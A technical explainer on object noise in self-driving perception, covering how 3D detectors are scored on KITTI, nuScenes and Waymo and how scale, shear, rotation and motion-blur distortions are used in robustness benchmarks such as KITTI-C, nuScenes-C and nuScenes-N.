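# Object noise in driving perception: unusual objects, scale, shear, rotation and motion blur as robustness tests

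## Background: how a driving system detects objects and how its errors are scored

A self-driving car's perception software turns raw sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, which the car needs to plan a path. Its central task is 3D object detection, which means finding each nearby car, pedestrian or cyclist and working out where it is, how large it is and which way it faces. Detectors learn to do this from recorded drives in which people have marked the objects by hand. They become less reliable when an object on the road differs too much from the ones in the recordings. Object noise is such variation in an object's kind, shape, size, state, viewing angle or movement, as opposed to fog or a sensor fault.

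Researchers measure the effect of object noise by comparing a detector's score on ordinary data with its score on altered or unusual data. The result depends heavily on the scoring rules, which differ between benchmarks.

### Camera images and LiDAR point clouds

A camera image is a grid of pixels, each holding a colour. It is rich in the edges and texture a detector needs to tell a cyclist from a signpost, but it does not record depth directly. A small car nearby and a large one further off can cover the same pixels, so the detector has to infer distance from indirect cues. According to *SARFusion* (2026), this inference is least reliable for distant, partly hidden and weakly textured objects.

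LiDAR measures distance directly. The sensor sends out laser pulses, and each echo becomes a point with three coordinates. All the points from one sweep form a point cloud. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical unit with 32 beams, 20 sweeps a second, a range of up to 70 m and an accuracy of about 2 cm. Each point can also carry the strength of the echo, which depends partly on how reflective the surface is. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) adds a measure of how far the pulse has stretched, because a weak and very stretched echo usually means dust, fog or rain rather than a solid object.

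LiDAR points have no colour, though, and they thin out quickly with distance. In Caesar and colleagues' dataset, a labelled object 3 m away has up to 12,000 LiDAR points, while one 80 m away has up to about 100. LiDAR is also expensive. In *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) give prices of $100 to $1,000 for a camera and $10,000 to $100,000 for a LiDAR, which partly explains why many carmakers favour cameras.

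### What a detector outputs, and the three types

For each object it finds, a 3D detector outputs a class (such as "car"), a box and a confidence score. Seven numbers define the box: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading, the direction the object faces on the ground plane. None of these numbers describes tilt, so the box is always upright, even for a lorry lying on its side.

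Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, sort detectors by their input:

- **Camera-only** detectors work from images. Monocular ones (FCOS3D, PGD) process each image separately. Multi-view ones (DETR3D, BEVFormer) combine the images from all the cameras before they predict anything, in BEVFormer's case on a map of the scene from above.
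- **LiDAR-only** detectors have to make sense of a sparse, unordered set of points. Many divide space into small cells called voxels and summarise the points in each. PointPillars stretches the cells into vertical columns, which turns the scene into a flat grid that a network can process like an image. Others, such as PointRCNN, work on the points themselves.
- **Fusion** detectors use both sensors. Some attach image features to individual LiDAR points, some attach them to candidate boxes, and BEVFusion converts both inputs into one shared bird's-eye view.

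Fusion has an obvious appeal, since images help with what an object is and LiDAR with where it is.

### Why a closed-set detector has no way to say "unknown"

According to *Beyond Known Objects* (2026), most deployed detectors are still closed-set, meaning they are trained and tested on a fixed list of classes and have no explicit mechanism for anything else. Training also includes a "background" category, which covers scenery, surfaces and all the non-target objects that the detector learns to ignore (*Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*, 2021).

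Suppose a mattress is lying in the lane and "mattress" is not on the detector's list of classes. The detector must either treat it as background and output nothing, or output one of the classes it has. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) separates two cases. If mattresses appeared in the training data as part of the background, they are "known unknowns", and the detector has had some training in rejecting them. If they never appeared, they are "unknown unknowns", and nobody can train a detector to reject them specifically.

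*Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites work by Dhamija and colleagues, who noticed that leading detectors often gave unknown objects a known label with high confidence, despite having a background category. Some researchers therefore compute a separate anomaly score, which rates how much an input differs from the training data.

The usual benchmarks barely measure how a detector handles objects outside their listed classes, because their ground truth, the human-made labels used for scoring, covers only those classes. Ignoring a mattress does not lower a detector's score, and labeling it "car" lowers the score as much as any other false detection would.

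### The three datasets

Most of the evidence on object noise comes from three public collections of recorded driving.

KITTI, the oldest of these datasets, was introduced by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* They drove a station wagon with four cameras and a 64-beam laser scanner around a mid-size city, nearby rural areas and highways, then hired annotators to draw 3D boxes in the point clouds. KITTI has boxes only for objects in front of the car, and it has no night or rain scenes. Its organisers don't release the test labels, so outside researchers usually hold out 3,769 of the 7,481 training frames and report results on those.

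nuScenes comes from Boston and Singapore: 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR covering the full circle around the car. About 19% of the labelled frames show rain and 12% show night. Caesar and colleagues deliberately picked scenes with rare things in them, such as ambulances and animals. Their annotators labelled 23 classes, but the detection task uses only ten, after a merging of similar classes and the removal of those with few examples. Even a labelled object can thus be one for which a nuScenes detector has no name.

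The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, recorded with five LiDARs and five cameras. It has far more boxes than the other two, partly because its annotators labelled ten frames a second, compared with two in nuScenes.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled LiDAR frames | 15,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 |
| Average points per frame | 120,000 | 34,000 | 177,000 |
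| 3D boxes | 80,000 | 1.4 million | 12 million |
| Classes in the detection task | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| A report counts as correct by | box overlap | distance between centres | box overlap (distance for signs) |

All three public sets are small by industrial standards. *STELLAR* (2026) describes 3D detectors trained on more than 50 million driving examples. Results on the public sets apply to the kind of detectors that academic groups can train, which may differ from those in commercial cars.

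### From boxes to a score

Scoring a detector first requires deciding whether a predicted box and a labelled box mark the same object. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones.

For example, a car is 4 m long, 2 m wide and 1.5 m high, and its predicted box has the right size and heading but is 0.8 m too far forward. The predicted and true boxes share 3.2 × 2 × 1.5 = 9.6 cubic metres and together cover 12 + 12 − 9.6 = 14.4 cubic metres. The IoU is 9.6 / 14.4, or about 0.67.

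A prediction that matches a labelled object well enough is a true positive, and one that does not is a false positive. A labelled object that no prediction matches is a false negative. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. A detector that outputs only its most confident predictions will have high precision and low recall. Lowering the confidence threshold tends to raise recall and reduce precision.

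Average precision (AP) sums up the whole trade-off for one class. Suppose a scene contains four cars and a detector makes five predictions, listed here from most to least confident:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

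AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where each recall level is assigned the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, and zero beyond that because the detector never found the fourth car. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, which papers usually print as 69. The missed car accounts for most of the lost area. The last false prediction doesn't lower AP, because no correct prediction comes after it.

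Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes. If the same detector scored 50 on pedestrians, its mAP over the two classes would be about 59. An engineer has to choose a confidence threshold before putting a detector on the road, and neither AP nor mAP describes how a car would behave at that particular threshold.

### The KITTI rule and the nuScenes rule

On KITTI, a predicted box counts as correct if its 3D overlap with the labelled box is at least 0.7 for a car, or 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. A second prediction for the same object counts as a false positive. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* (2012) defines three levels of difficulty by how tall an object is in the image and how much of it is out of view, and ranks detectors on the middle level, "moderate". In October 2019 the organisers began calculating AP at 40 recall levels instead of 11, so earlier and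 later figures are not strictly comparable.

The overlap rule is strict enough that the box in the example above, 0.8 m out of place, fails it. A box with exactly the right centre but sides that are all 12% too short also fails, because its IoU is 0.88 cubed, or about 0.68. The same position error reduces the overlap more for small objects. If a pedestrian's box is 0.9 m long, a 0.8 m error leaves an IoU of about 0.06. An otherwise correct car box that faces exactly backwards passes with an IoU of 1, because reversing a box doesn't change its overlap. Sun and colleagues, who use the same two thresholds for vehicles and pedestrians on Waymo, therefore introduced a variant of average precision called APH, which weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading.

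nuScenes drops overlap altogether. Caesar and colleagues measure the distance between the two centres on the ground plane and compute AP four times, accepting errors of up to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. mAP is then the average over the ten classes and the four distances. The box that was 0.8 m out now passes at three of the four thresholds, and the undersized one passes at all of them. The authors had two reasons: they wanted to separate finding an object from judging its size and heading, and overlap made it hard to compare camera-only detectors, which tend to misjudge distance.

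Size and heading come back in through the nuScenes detection score (NDS). For every prediction within 2 m of its object, the benchmark records five errors: position (in metres), size (1 minus the overlap once the boxes share a centre and heading), heading (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attribute, for instance whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. It averages each over the classes, caps it at 1, and combines them with mAP:

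NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors]

Half the score thus depends on finding objects and half on describing them well. Two detectors from 2019, the camera-only MonoDIS and the LiDAR-only PointPillars, had almost the same mAP, 30.4 and 30.5, but their NDS was 38.4 and 45.3. MonoDIS had an average velocity error of 1.55 m/s, which is above the cap and so earned no credit for velocity. Its average position error was 0.74 m, compared with 0.52 m for PointPillars. PointPillars scored higher on cars, 68.4 to 47.8, while MonoDIS scored higher on bicycles, 24.5 to 1.1. Thin bicycle frames return few laser echoes, but MonoDIS was also trained on rare classes more often, so the sensor may not account for the whole bicycle gap.

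The choice of rule can change how detectors rank. Caesar and colleagues scored the same detectors on the same data under both rules. The camera-only detectors all scored zero on pedestrians and bicycles under the overlap rule, so they could not be ranked against each other. Under the distance rule, the camera-only detector MonoDIS beat both LiDAR detectors on bicycles. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) also criticizes the overlap rule for rejecting camera-only detections that are reasonable apart from a modest depth error, and proposes a score that tolerates such errors up to a set limit.

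The effect shows in the scores that Dong and colleagues report for unaltered data. On KITTI's moderate-difficulty cars, LiDAR-only detectors score between 78 and 84 and camera-only detectors between 7 and 11. On nuScenes, LiDAR-only detectors score 28 to 59, camera-only detectors 23 to 42, and fusion detectors 64 to 68. Dong and colleagues attribute the narrower gap on nuScenes to its multiple camera views. That is probably part of the reason, but the comparison by Caesar and colleagues suggests that the scoring rule also contributes. Camera-only detectors score so low on KITTI that a further drop is hard to interpret. A drop in a LiDAR detector's KITTI score is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it could mean that the detector missed a car entirely or that the overlap for a detected car slipped from 0.71 to 0.69.

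## Object noise: definition, boundaries and how the distortions are applied

In *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) define object noise as "the diversity of shapes and states, viewing angles of the object itself", where this makes the object hard to recognise. It is one of their three types of natural distribution shift, their term for driving conditions that a system rarely met in training. The other two are environment noise and sensor noise. Environment noise is disturbance from the surroundings while the sensors record, such as snow, rain, fog or sunlight. Sensor noise comes from the sensors' own limits and defects, and they test it by adding three kinds of random error to the data.

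They list four main kinds of object noise: scale, shear (a slanting of the object), rotation and motion blur. The two photographs that illustrate the category instead show a novel object in one and an anomalous object in the other. Both come from CODA, a collection of rare road scenes.

The list and the photographs need different tests. A car stretched by 10% in software is still a car, so a detector has the right class for it, and the test is whether the detector still finds the car and measures it accurately. A mattress is a different problem because a closed-set detector has no class for it. A good score on the four distortions is therefore weak evidence, at best, about how a detector handles novel objects.

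The definition, read literally, also depends on the detector, because an odd shape that every detector recognises would not count as noise. Benchmark builders sensibly ignore this. They distort every labelled object and measure how much harder it becomes to recognise.

### Cases at the boundary

Mud caked on a lorry is object noise because it is part of the lorry's state, but mud on the windshield in front of the camera is not. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, put dirt on the windshield in the same group as dead pixels. None of the four distortions imitates a muddy lorry. The closest tests use LiDAR data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, shift or delete some of an object's points to imitate rough or dark surfaces, and Dong and colleagues do much the same to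 imitate different materials.

It is less clear whether a cyclist half hidden by a parked van counts as object noise. Li, Liu and colleagues limit their definition to "the object itself", which would exclude this case because nothing about the cyclist is unusual. Dong and colleagues nevertheless treat occlusion as an object-level problem, since it removes points from inside the object's box. Li, Wang and colleagues list it as a possible cause of both scene-level and object-level distortions. It seems better to keep occlusion by other things separate from object noise, because it can hide an ordinary cyclist, and training on more varied cyclists would not obviously help. Self-occlusion is different because it follows directly from the viewing angle, as when a car seen from behind hides its own front.

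A car can look blurred because it moved or because the camera did, since blur depends on how far the car shifts relative to the camera during the exposure. If the recording car jolts, the lamp posts blur along with the traffic, whereas if a car crosses in front of a stationary camera, only that car blurs. When the images are cropped to the car alone, the two cases can look the same.

Researchers classify motion blur differently. Li, Liu and colleagues list it as object noise, but their example photograph of motion blur appears under sensor noise. Dong and colleagues have a separate motion category with two distortions. One is motion blur of the camera image, which they attribute to driving too fast. The other is a moving-object distortion, which shifts points within one object's box and blurs its image patch. Only the moving-object distortion clearly fits the definition of object noise. Li,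 Liu and colleagues do not specify in their text whether their motion blur covers the whole image or just the objects, so their motion-blur score may partly reflect a camera problem.

A deliberate attack differs from all of these cases because someone designs the change to make a model fail, whereas object noise arises without that intent.

### Other ways of dividing the field

The schemes disagree partly because they have different purposes. Breitenstein and colleagues wanted to help engineers find unusual situations in recordings, so they rank them by how hard they are to detect. In their scheme, a lion in the street is an object-level case because the animal itself is the anomaly, while a fallen tree there is a scene-level case because trees are familiar and only the location is wrong. The highest level covers scenarios that only a sequence of images can reveal, such as a person stepping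 out from behind a construction trailer. The lion would be a novel object under the wording of Li, Liu and colleagues, and the tree would probably be an anomalous one.

Li, Wang and colleagues had the more practical aim of altering point clouds with a program, so they divided distortions into those that affect the whole scene and those that affect only the points on objects.

| | Sorted by | Groups |
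|---|---|---|
| Breitenstein and colleagues | difficulty of detection | pixel, domain, object, scene, scenario |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | part of the point cloud that changes | scene, object |
| Dong and colleagues | source of the distortion | weather, sensor, motion, object, alignment between sensors |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | source of the distortion | environment, sensor, object |

The word "object" thus covers different things in each row. Of Dong and colleagues' eight object-level distortions, five only disturb or remove LiDAR points, and three (shear, scale and rotation) change an object's geometry. An average reported as "robustness to object-level corruptions" can therefore mostly reflect missing points, so it helps to check which distortions it includes.

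### From whole images to single objects

The first of these tests altered entire images. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) examined three neural networks that steer a car from camera images, all highly placed entries in a competition run by the online school Udacity. One experiment applied seven transformations, including enlargement, shear, rotation and blur, to 1,000 recorded images at ten settings each, which gave 70,000 new images. None of the four blur filters used smears the image in one direction as movement does.

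The networks had no boxes to predict, so Tian and colleagues needed another way to recognise a fault. They reasoned that a small change to the picture should leave the steering angle nearly the same. For each altered image they therefore required that

(human's angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × average squared error on the original images,

where λ sets the tolerance. The method turned up thousands of suspected faults, but it has a limit that they point out themselves. After a rotation of 30 degrees, nobody can define the correct steering angle without looking at what the picture now contains. They therefore reported faults only for changes, such as small rotations, that should barely affect the right answer. The same problem returns in object detection, where it concerns the labelled box.

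Transforming the whole image is also a poor way to test object noise. Enlarging a picture enlarges the road, the kerb and the cars together, much as a longer lens would. Tian and colleagues intended these transformations to imitate changes of camera perspective as well as movements of objects. A single overlong lorry in an otherwise normal street is a different test, because only the lorry differs from what the network has learned.

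The now-standard format came from image classification, where a network assigns one label to a whole picture. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a distorted copy of the test images in the photo collection ImageNet. It has 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Hendrycks and Dietterich measured average performance over this set and asked researchers not to train on it, because it was meant to test networks on distortions absent from their training.

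ImageNet-C contains motion blur, which Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute to a fast-moving camera, but no scaling or rotation. Those appear in a companion set, ImageNet-P, made of short sequences in which a picture turns, tilts or changes size slightly from frame to frame. Its metric is how often the network's label changes between consecutive frames, so a network that keeps giving the same wrong label can still score well.

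Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, used the 15 corruptions to test detectors that draw 2D boxes on images. One of their three test sets, Cityscapes-C, contains street scenes. All 15 still affect the whole image, and nearly all leave every car where it was, so the original boxes remain correct and can be reused as labels.

Datasets with labelled 3D boxes made it possible to change one object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues did this for LiDAR points in 2022. Dong and colleagues extended it to camera images as well in 2023. This created a new difficulty, because a fusion detector should receive a car that has changed in the same way in the point cloud and in the image.

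### The procedure, step by step

Dong and colleagues address this difficulty for scale, shear and rotation with a five-step procedure that applies the same transformation to both the points and the image patch of an object.

1. Take an object's labelled 3D box and select the LiDAR points inside it. All other points stay as they are.
2. Multiply the coordinates of the selected points by a 3 × 3 matrix. The numbers in the matrix determine whether the object grows, slants or turns, and the severity level sets the range from which the program draws them.
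3. Apply the same matrix to the eight corners of the box.
4. Use the calibration between LiDAR and camera to calculate where each corner appears in the image, before and after the change. This gives eight pairs of pixel positions.
5. Warp the image so that each old corner position moves to its new one and the pixels around it follow smoothly.

Step 4 uses ordinary perspective projection. Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and a corner of the box is 25 m ahead and 1 m to the right of the line of sight. The corner appears 1,000 × 1 / 25 = 40 pixels to the right of the image centre. If the transformation moves the corner to 1.2 m right of the line of sight at the same distance ahead, it appears at 48 pixels, so this part of the image must shift 8 pixels to the right.

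Step 5 uses a thin plate spline, which scikit-image's *Use thin-plate splines for image warping* explains by analogy with a thin metal sheet lying over the image. At each of the eight old corner positions, the sheet is bent up or down by the number of pixels that the corner has to move sideways. The sheet resists bending, so it forms a smooth surface between those positions, and its height above any other pixel is that pixel's sideways shift. A second sheet gives the vertical shifts.

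The warp can only rearrange pixels that the camera recorded. It cannot show the side of a car that was out of view, and moving the LiDAR points does not add the echoes that a larger car would have returned.

### Where the transformation is centred

Coordinates in a point cloud usually start at the sensor. That makes step 2 less innocent than it looks.

Suppose a program enlarges a car by 20% in every direction, and the car's centre is 25 m ahead. Multiplying the car's coordinates by 1.2 also moves the centre to 30 m. To keep the car in place, the program has to subtract the centre's coordinates, multiply by 1.2, and then add the centre's coordinates back.

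The effect of the other matrices also depends on the point they are applied around. For a car 25 m ahead, a rotation of 10 degrees around the car's own centre turns it on the spot, while the same rotation around the sensor also moves it about 4.4 m to one side. A shear that raises each point by 10% of its forward distance from the car's centre tilts a 4 m car so that one end rises 20 cm and the other sinks 20 cm. If the distance is measured from the sensor, the shear also lifts the whole car by 2.5 m.

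This kind of error would especially confuse a fusion detector. A car that is 20% larger and 20% further away covers almost the same pixels, so the image would hardly change while the LiDAR points moved by 5 m.

### Whether the labels follow the object

After transforming an object, evaluators must choose whether to compare the detector's output with the original labelled box or with one transformed in the same way as the object.

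Consider the enlarged car again, and a detector that draws a perfect box around the car as it now appears in the data:

| Enlarged around | Label | Overlap with label | Distance between centres | KITTI rule | nuScenes distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the car's centre | updated | 1 | 0 m | correct | correct |
| the car's centre | original | 0.58 | 0 m | wrong | correct |
| the sensor | updated | 1 | 0 m | correct | correct |
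| the sensor | original | 0 | 5 m | wrong | wrong |

If the original label is kept, the KITTI rule penalises the detector for measuring the distorted car accurately. The nuScenes distance rule is less strict as long as the transformation is centred on the car, because the centre does not move. The size mismatch then lowers only the size component of the nuScenes detection score. So if a distortion lowers scores far more on KITTI than on nuScenes, outdated labels are one possible reason.

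The correct label depends on what the distortion represents. The original box is correct if the distortion imitates a faulty measurement of an ordinary car, because the real car has not changed, but the new box is correct if it imitates a larger car. Object noise by definition concerns the object, which favours updating the labels.

Li, Wang and colleagues update the labels for scale, rotation and translation (a small shift in position). When they change an object's height, they also move it so that it still stands on the road. They mention no such update for shear or for free-form deformation, which bends an object irregularly. This may be because the standard 3D box is always upright, so no box fits a slanted car neatly, and any new label would require judging how large the slanted car is.

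In the README that Dong and colleagues publish with their code, the function that warps the image takes the centre of each box as well as its corners. It would need the centres to transform each object in place, so the call is consistent with distortions centred on each object, but does not prove that they are.

The example code, however, suggests that the labels were left unchanged. The shear example stores only the altered image, the longer sample for a full test run stores altered images and points, and neither replaces the labelled boxes. Dong and colleagues therefore probably scored scale, shear and rotation against the original boxes. If so, part of the drops they report comes from the scoring.

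According to the README, the image function takes one matrix for all the boxes in a picture, so every car in it slants the same way, unlike in real traffic. The README's example also generates the image's shear matrix from random numbers, while the examples for LiDAR distortions pass only the severity and the objects' boxes or the frame number. Unless another part of the code synchronizes the random draws, a fusion detector could receive a car that leans left in the point cloud and right in the image. That would contradict the stated aim of consistent changes, so anyone who reuses the code should check for this before testing fusion detectors.

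### The benchmarks

Five test sets supply most of the measurements for the four distortions.

| | LiDAR benchmark of Li, Wang and colleagues | KITTI-C | nuScenes-C | Waymo-C | nuScenes-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | KITTI | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo | nuScenes |
| Distortions | 25 | 24 | 27 | 27 | 11 |
| Severity | all five levels | all five levels | all five levels | all five levels | random, from 1 to 5 |
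| LiDAR-only detectors | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera-only detectors | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fusion detectors | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Li, Wang and colleagues describe their benchmark as containing 1,122,150 examples, which is 7,481 scenes × 25 distortions × 6 severities. The lowest severity is the unaltered scene, so each clean scene is counted 25 times and 935,125 of the examples are distorted. Of the 25 distortions, 13 affect the whole scene and 12 affect only the objects. The detectors were trained on ordinary KITTI data, and the distortions appeared only in the test. Most of the analysis concerns cars because only four of the eight detectors also handle pedestrians and cyclists.

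Dong and colleagues built KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C by applying a common toolkit to the validation set of each dataset. KITTI-C lacks three of the 27 distortions. Two need information about timing or the car's own position that KITTI does not provide. The third narrows the LiDAR's field of view, which is pointless because KITTI only has boxes in front of the car. None of the three is an object-level distortion, so for object noise the sets are comparable in content, though not in scoring. Dong and colleagues distort every frame, even the few that already show a similar effect. This keeps the comparison between distortions fair, but those few frames then have both the original effect and the added one.

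Waymo-C has results for only three detectors, one for each sensor type, so the effect of the sensor is hard to separate from that of the detector's design.

nuScenes-N, by Li, Liu and colleagues, is the only one of the five built around the category of object noise in their sense. It applies four environment, three sensor and four object distortions to the nuScenes validation data. The two detectors, FCOS3D and PGD, are both monocular. Li, Liu and colleagues give no formulas or numerical ranges for the distortions.

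nuScenes-N is harder to interpret than the others because its severity is random, and the description doesn't make clear whether the program draws a new severity for every image or only once for each distortion. If it draws for every image, the average over thousands of images fairly summarizes all five levels. If it draws only once for each distortion, scale may have run at level 5 and shear at level 1, and the ranking of the distortions would mean little. In either case, there is no curve of score against severity to show where a detector begins to fail.

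It is also unclear which classes the scores cover. Li, Liu and colleagues state that the results are for cars, but the mAP scores on unaltered data, 29.8 for FCOS3D and 31.7 for PGD, match those they give in a separate experiment on attacks, where they compute mAP over ten classes. The remark about cars may be a mistake. If it is correct, the clean and distorted scores may cover different classes, which would make the size of every drop unreliable.

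### Corruption error and relative corruption error

A drop in score needs a unit, and the benchmarks do not agree on one. For Hendrycks and Dietterich, corruption error is a comparison with AlexNet, an early neural network for image classification:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates over five severities / the same sum for AlexNet

A network's score on a corruption is its number of errors divided by AlexNet's, multiplied by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption. Dividing by AlexNet's errors compensates for some corruptions being harder than others. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 78 on motion blur, which means it makes 78% as many errors as AlexNet on the same blurred images.

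A network can lower its average corruption error just by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore add a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images to compare only the error that the corruption adds. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the average corruption error fell from 100 to about 77, but the relative version showed almost no gain in robustness.

Research on driving has kept the names but changed the formulas. In the LiDAR benchmark of Li, Wang and colleagues, corruption error is a plain difference:

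corruption error = clean score − distorted score

Here the score is AP averaged over KITTI's three levels of difficulty. Dong and colleagues instead divide the drop by the starting point:

relative corruption error = (clean AP − distorted AP) / clean AP

Suppose a distortion takes a LiDAR-only detector from 80 to 60 and a camera-only detector from 10 to 5. The LiDAR detector has the larger corruption error (20 points against 5), but the camera detector has the larger relative corruption error (50% against 25%). Either measure alone would mislead readers about which detector degraded more. Reports should therefore always give the clean and distorted scores alongside the percentage, especially for camera-only detectors on KITTI, whose clean scores are so low.

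Michaelis and colleagues report the share of its clean performance that a detector keeps on corrupted images, while relative corruption error measures the share it loses. Their Faster R-CNN detector, for example, scored 36.4 on clean Cityscapes images and averaged 12.2 on the corrupted ones. It kept about a third of its performance, which corresponds to a relative corruption error of about two thirds.

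None of these figures shows whether a detector missed the car or misjudged its box. Li, Wang and colleagues partly separate the two by sorting wrong output boxes into three groups: those that touch an object of the right class but do not match it well enough, those that touch an object but give it the wrong class, and those that touch no object. They measure how much each group grows under a distortion. The third group's label, "missed detection", is misleading because a box that touches no object is a false alarm. The drop in recall, which they also report, is a better measure of how many more objects the detector misses under a distortion.

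Averages over many distortions need even more care. Dong and colleagues warn that their overall averages are not comparable between types of detector, since a LiDAR-only detector is never tested on image noise and a camera-only detector is never tested on missing LiDAR points. An unweighted average also treats every distortion as equally important. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness accounts for how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their benchmark, like the later ones for driving, gives each distortion the same weight. For most kinds of object noise, nobody has measured those frequencies well enough to use them as weights.

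## Scale

In driving perception, "scale" refers to an object's true size, its apparent size, or a distortion used as a test. True size is the object's length, width and height in metres. Apparent size is the number of pixels the object covers in a camera image, which depends on its true size and its distance. The scale distortion stretches or shrinks a recorded object to imitate one of unusual true size. It changes the object's measured size in LiDAR data, where points have positions in metres, but can change only its apparent size in an image.

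### The scaling matrix

A scale distortion multiplies the three coordinates of every point on an object by three factors:

(x, y, z) → (a·x, b·y, c·z)

In matrix form, scaling is a 3 × 3 matrix with a, b and c on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros keep the axes separate, so scaling can make a car longer, wider or taller but cannot shear or rotate it. A factor of 1 leaves a dimension unchanged.

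Li, Wang and colleagues pick one dimension of an object at random and lengthen or shorten it by 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20%, depending on the severity. If they pick length, a 4 m car becomes 3.84 or 4.16 m long at the lowest of the five severities and 3.2 or 4.8 m long at the highest. They resize the labelled box to match. Dong and colleagues use the same five percentages but scale all three dimensions, and they probably keep the original boxes as labels. The same severity can therefore mean a much larger change in their benchmarks, where a car that grows by 20% in every dimension gains 73% in volume.

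### LiDAR detectors find the car but misjudge the box

Scaling objects lowers the car AP of the eight LiDAR detectors that Li, Wang and colleagues tested by an average of 6.97 points, from clean scores between 81 and 87. The average loss grows with severity, from 0.46 points at the lowest level to 2.34, 5.23, 9.65 and 17.16 at the next four levels.

The loss probably accelerates because KITTI's overlap rule tolerates some error, and small stretches can stay within that limit while larger ones exceed it. Suppose a detector outputs a box of the usual size, 4 m by 2 m, but places it 25 cm too far to one side. If the car is also that size, the overlap is 0.78, which is above the required 0.7. If the car is 4.16 m long, the overlap is 0.75 and the box still passes. If it is 4.8 m long, the overlap is 0.66 and the box counts as wrong.

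The types of error fit this explanation. Under scaling, the share of output boxes that overlap a car too little to count as correct rises by 3.28 percentage points, while the share that touch no object rises by only 0.07 points. Pedestrians lose 3.73 AP points, less than cars, perhaps because their overlap threshold is looser, at 0.5.

The nuScenes distance rule ignores box size, so it penalises scaling less than KITTI's rule does. In the benchmarks of Dong and colleagues, scaling lowers the score of the LiDAR detector PointPillars from 78.41 to 70.29 on KITTI-C but only from 27.69 to 27.29 on nuScenes-C. The small drop on nuScenes-C also suggests that the program scaled the LiDAR points around each object's own centre. If it had scaled them around the sensor, many cars would have moved metres away from their original labels, and the score would almost certainly have fallen much further.

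### Camera detectors lose most of their score

Scaling does far more damage to camera-only detectors. These are the nuScenes-C results of Dong and colleagues, averaged over the five severities:

| Detector | Input | Clean mAP | mAP under scaling | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | camera | 23.86 | 6.75 | 72% |
| PGD | camera | 23.19 | 6.57 | 72% |
| DETR3D | camera | 34.71 | 12.02 | 65% |
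| BEVFormer | camera | 41.65 | 17.64 | 58% |
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 27.69 | 27.29 | 1% |
| SSN | LiDAR | 46.65 | 45.98 | 1% |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 59.28 | 51.13 | 14% |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.17 | 56.79 | 12% |
| TransFusion | both | 66.38 | 64.13 | 3% |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.45 | 64.57 | 6% |

CenterPoint's performance loss looks inconsistent with those of the other two LiDAR detectors. Its mAP under scaling matches its mAP under Gaussian noise on the objects' points to two decimals, and its NDS values also match. One of the entries may be a copying error.

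Li, Liu and colleagues find similarly large drops on nuScenes-N, where FCOS3D falls from 29.8 to 6.57 and PGD from 31.7 to 6.82. Scale is the most damaging of the four object distortions for both detectors, but the random severities make that ranking less certain.

Detectors that fuse cameras with LiDAR clearly do better under scaling than camera-only detectors, but they can lose more accuracy than LiDAR-only detectors when the scaling also changes the image. On KITTI-C, the two fusion detectors lose 13.7 and 16.4 points under scaling, while the six LiDAR-only detectors lose between 5.0 and 9.1.

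### Why a change in size becomes an error in distance

The likely reason for the camera results is the geometry of a pinhole camera:

height in the image = focal length × true height / distance

A camera measures only a car's height in the image. To calculate distance, a detector also needs the car's true height, which it can estimate only from the cars in its training data.

Take a focal length of 1,250 pixels and a car 1.5 m tall at 30 m. The car appears 1,250 × 1.5 / 30 = 62.5 pixels tall. A car 10% taller at the same place appears 68.75 pixels tall. If the detector still assumes 1.5 m, it places the car at 1,250 × 1.5 / 68.75 = 27.3 m, an error of 2.7 m. The same calculation for the lowest and highest severities gives:

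| True height | Height in image | Inferred distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 50 pixels | 37.5 m | 7.5 m too far |
| 4% shorter | 60 pixels | 31.3 m | 1.3 m too far |
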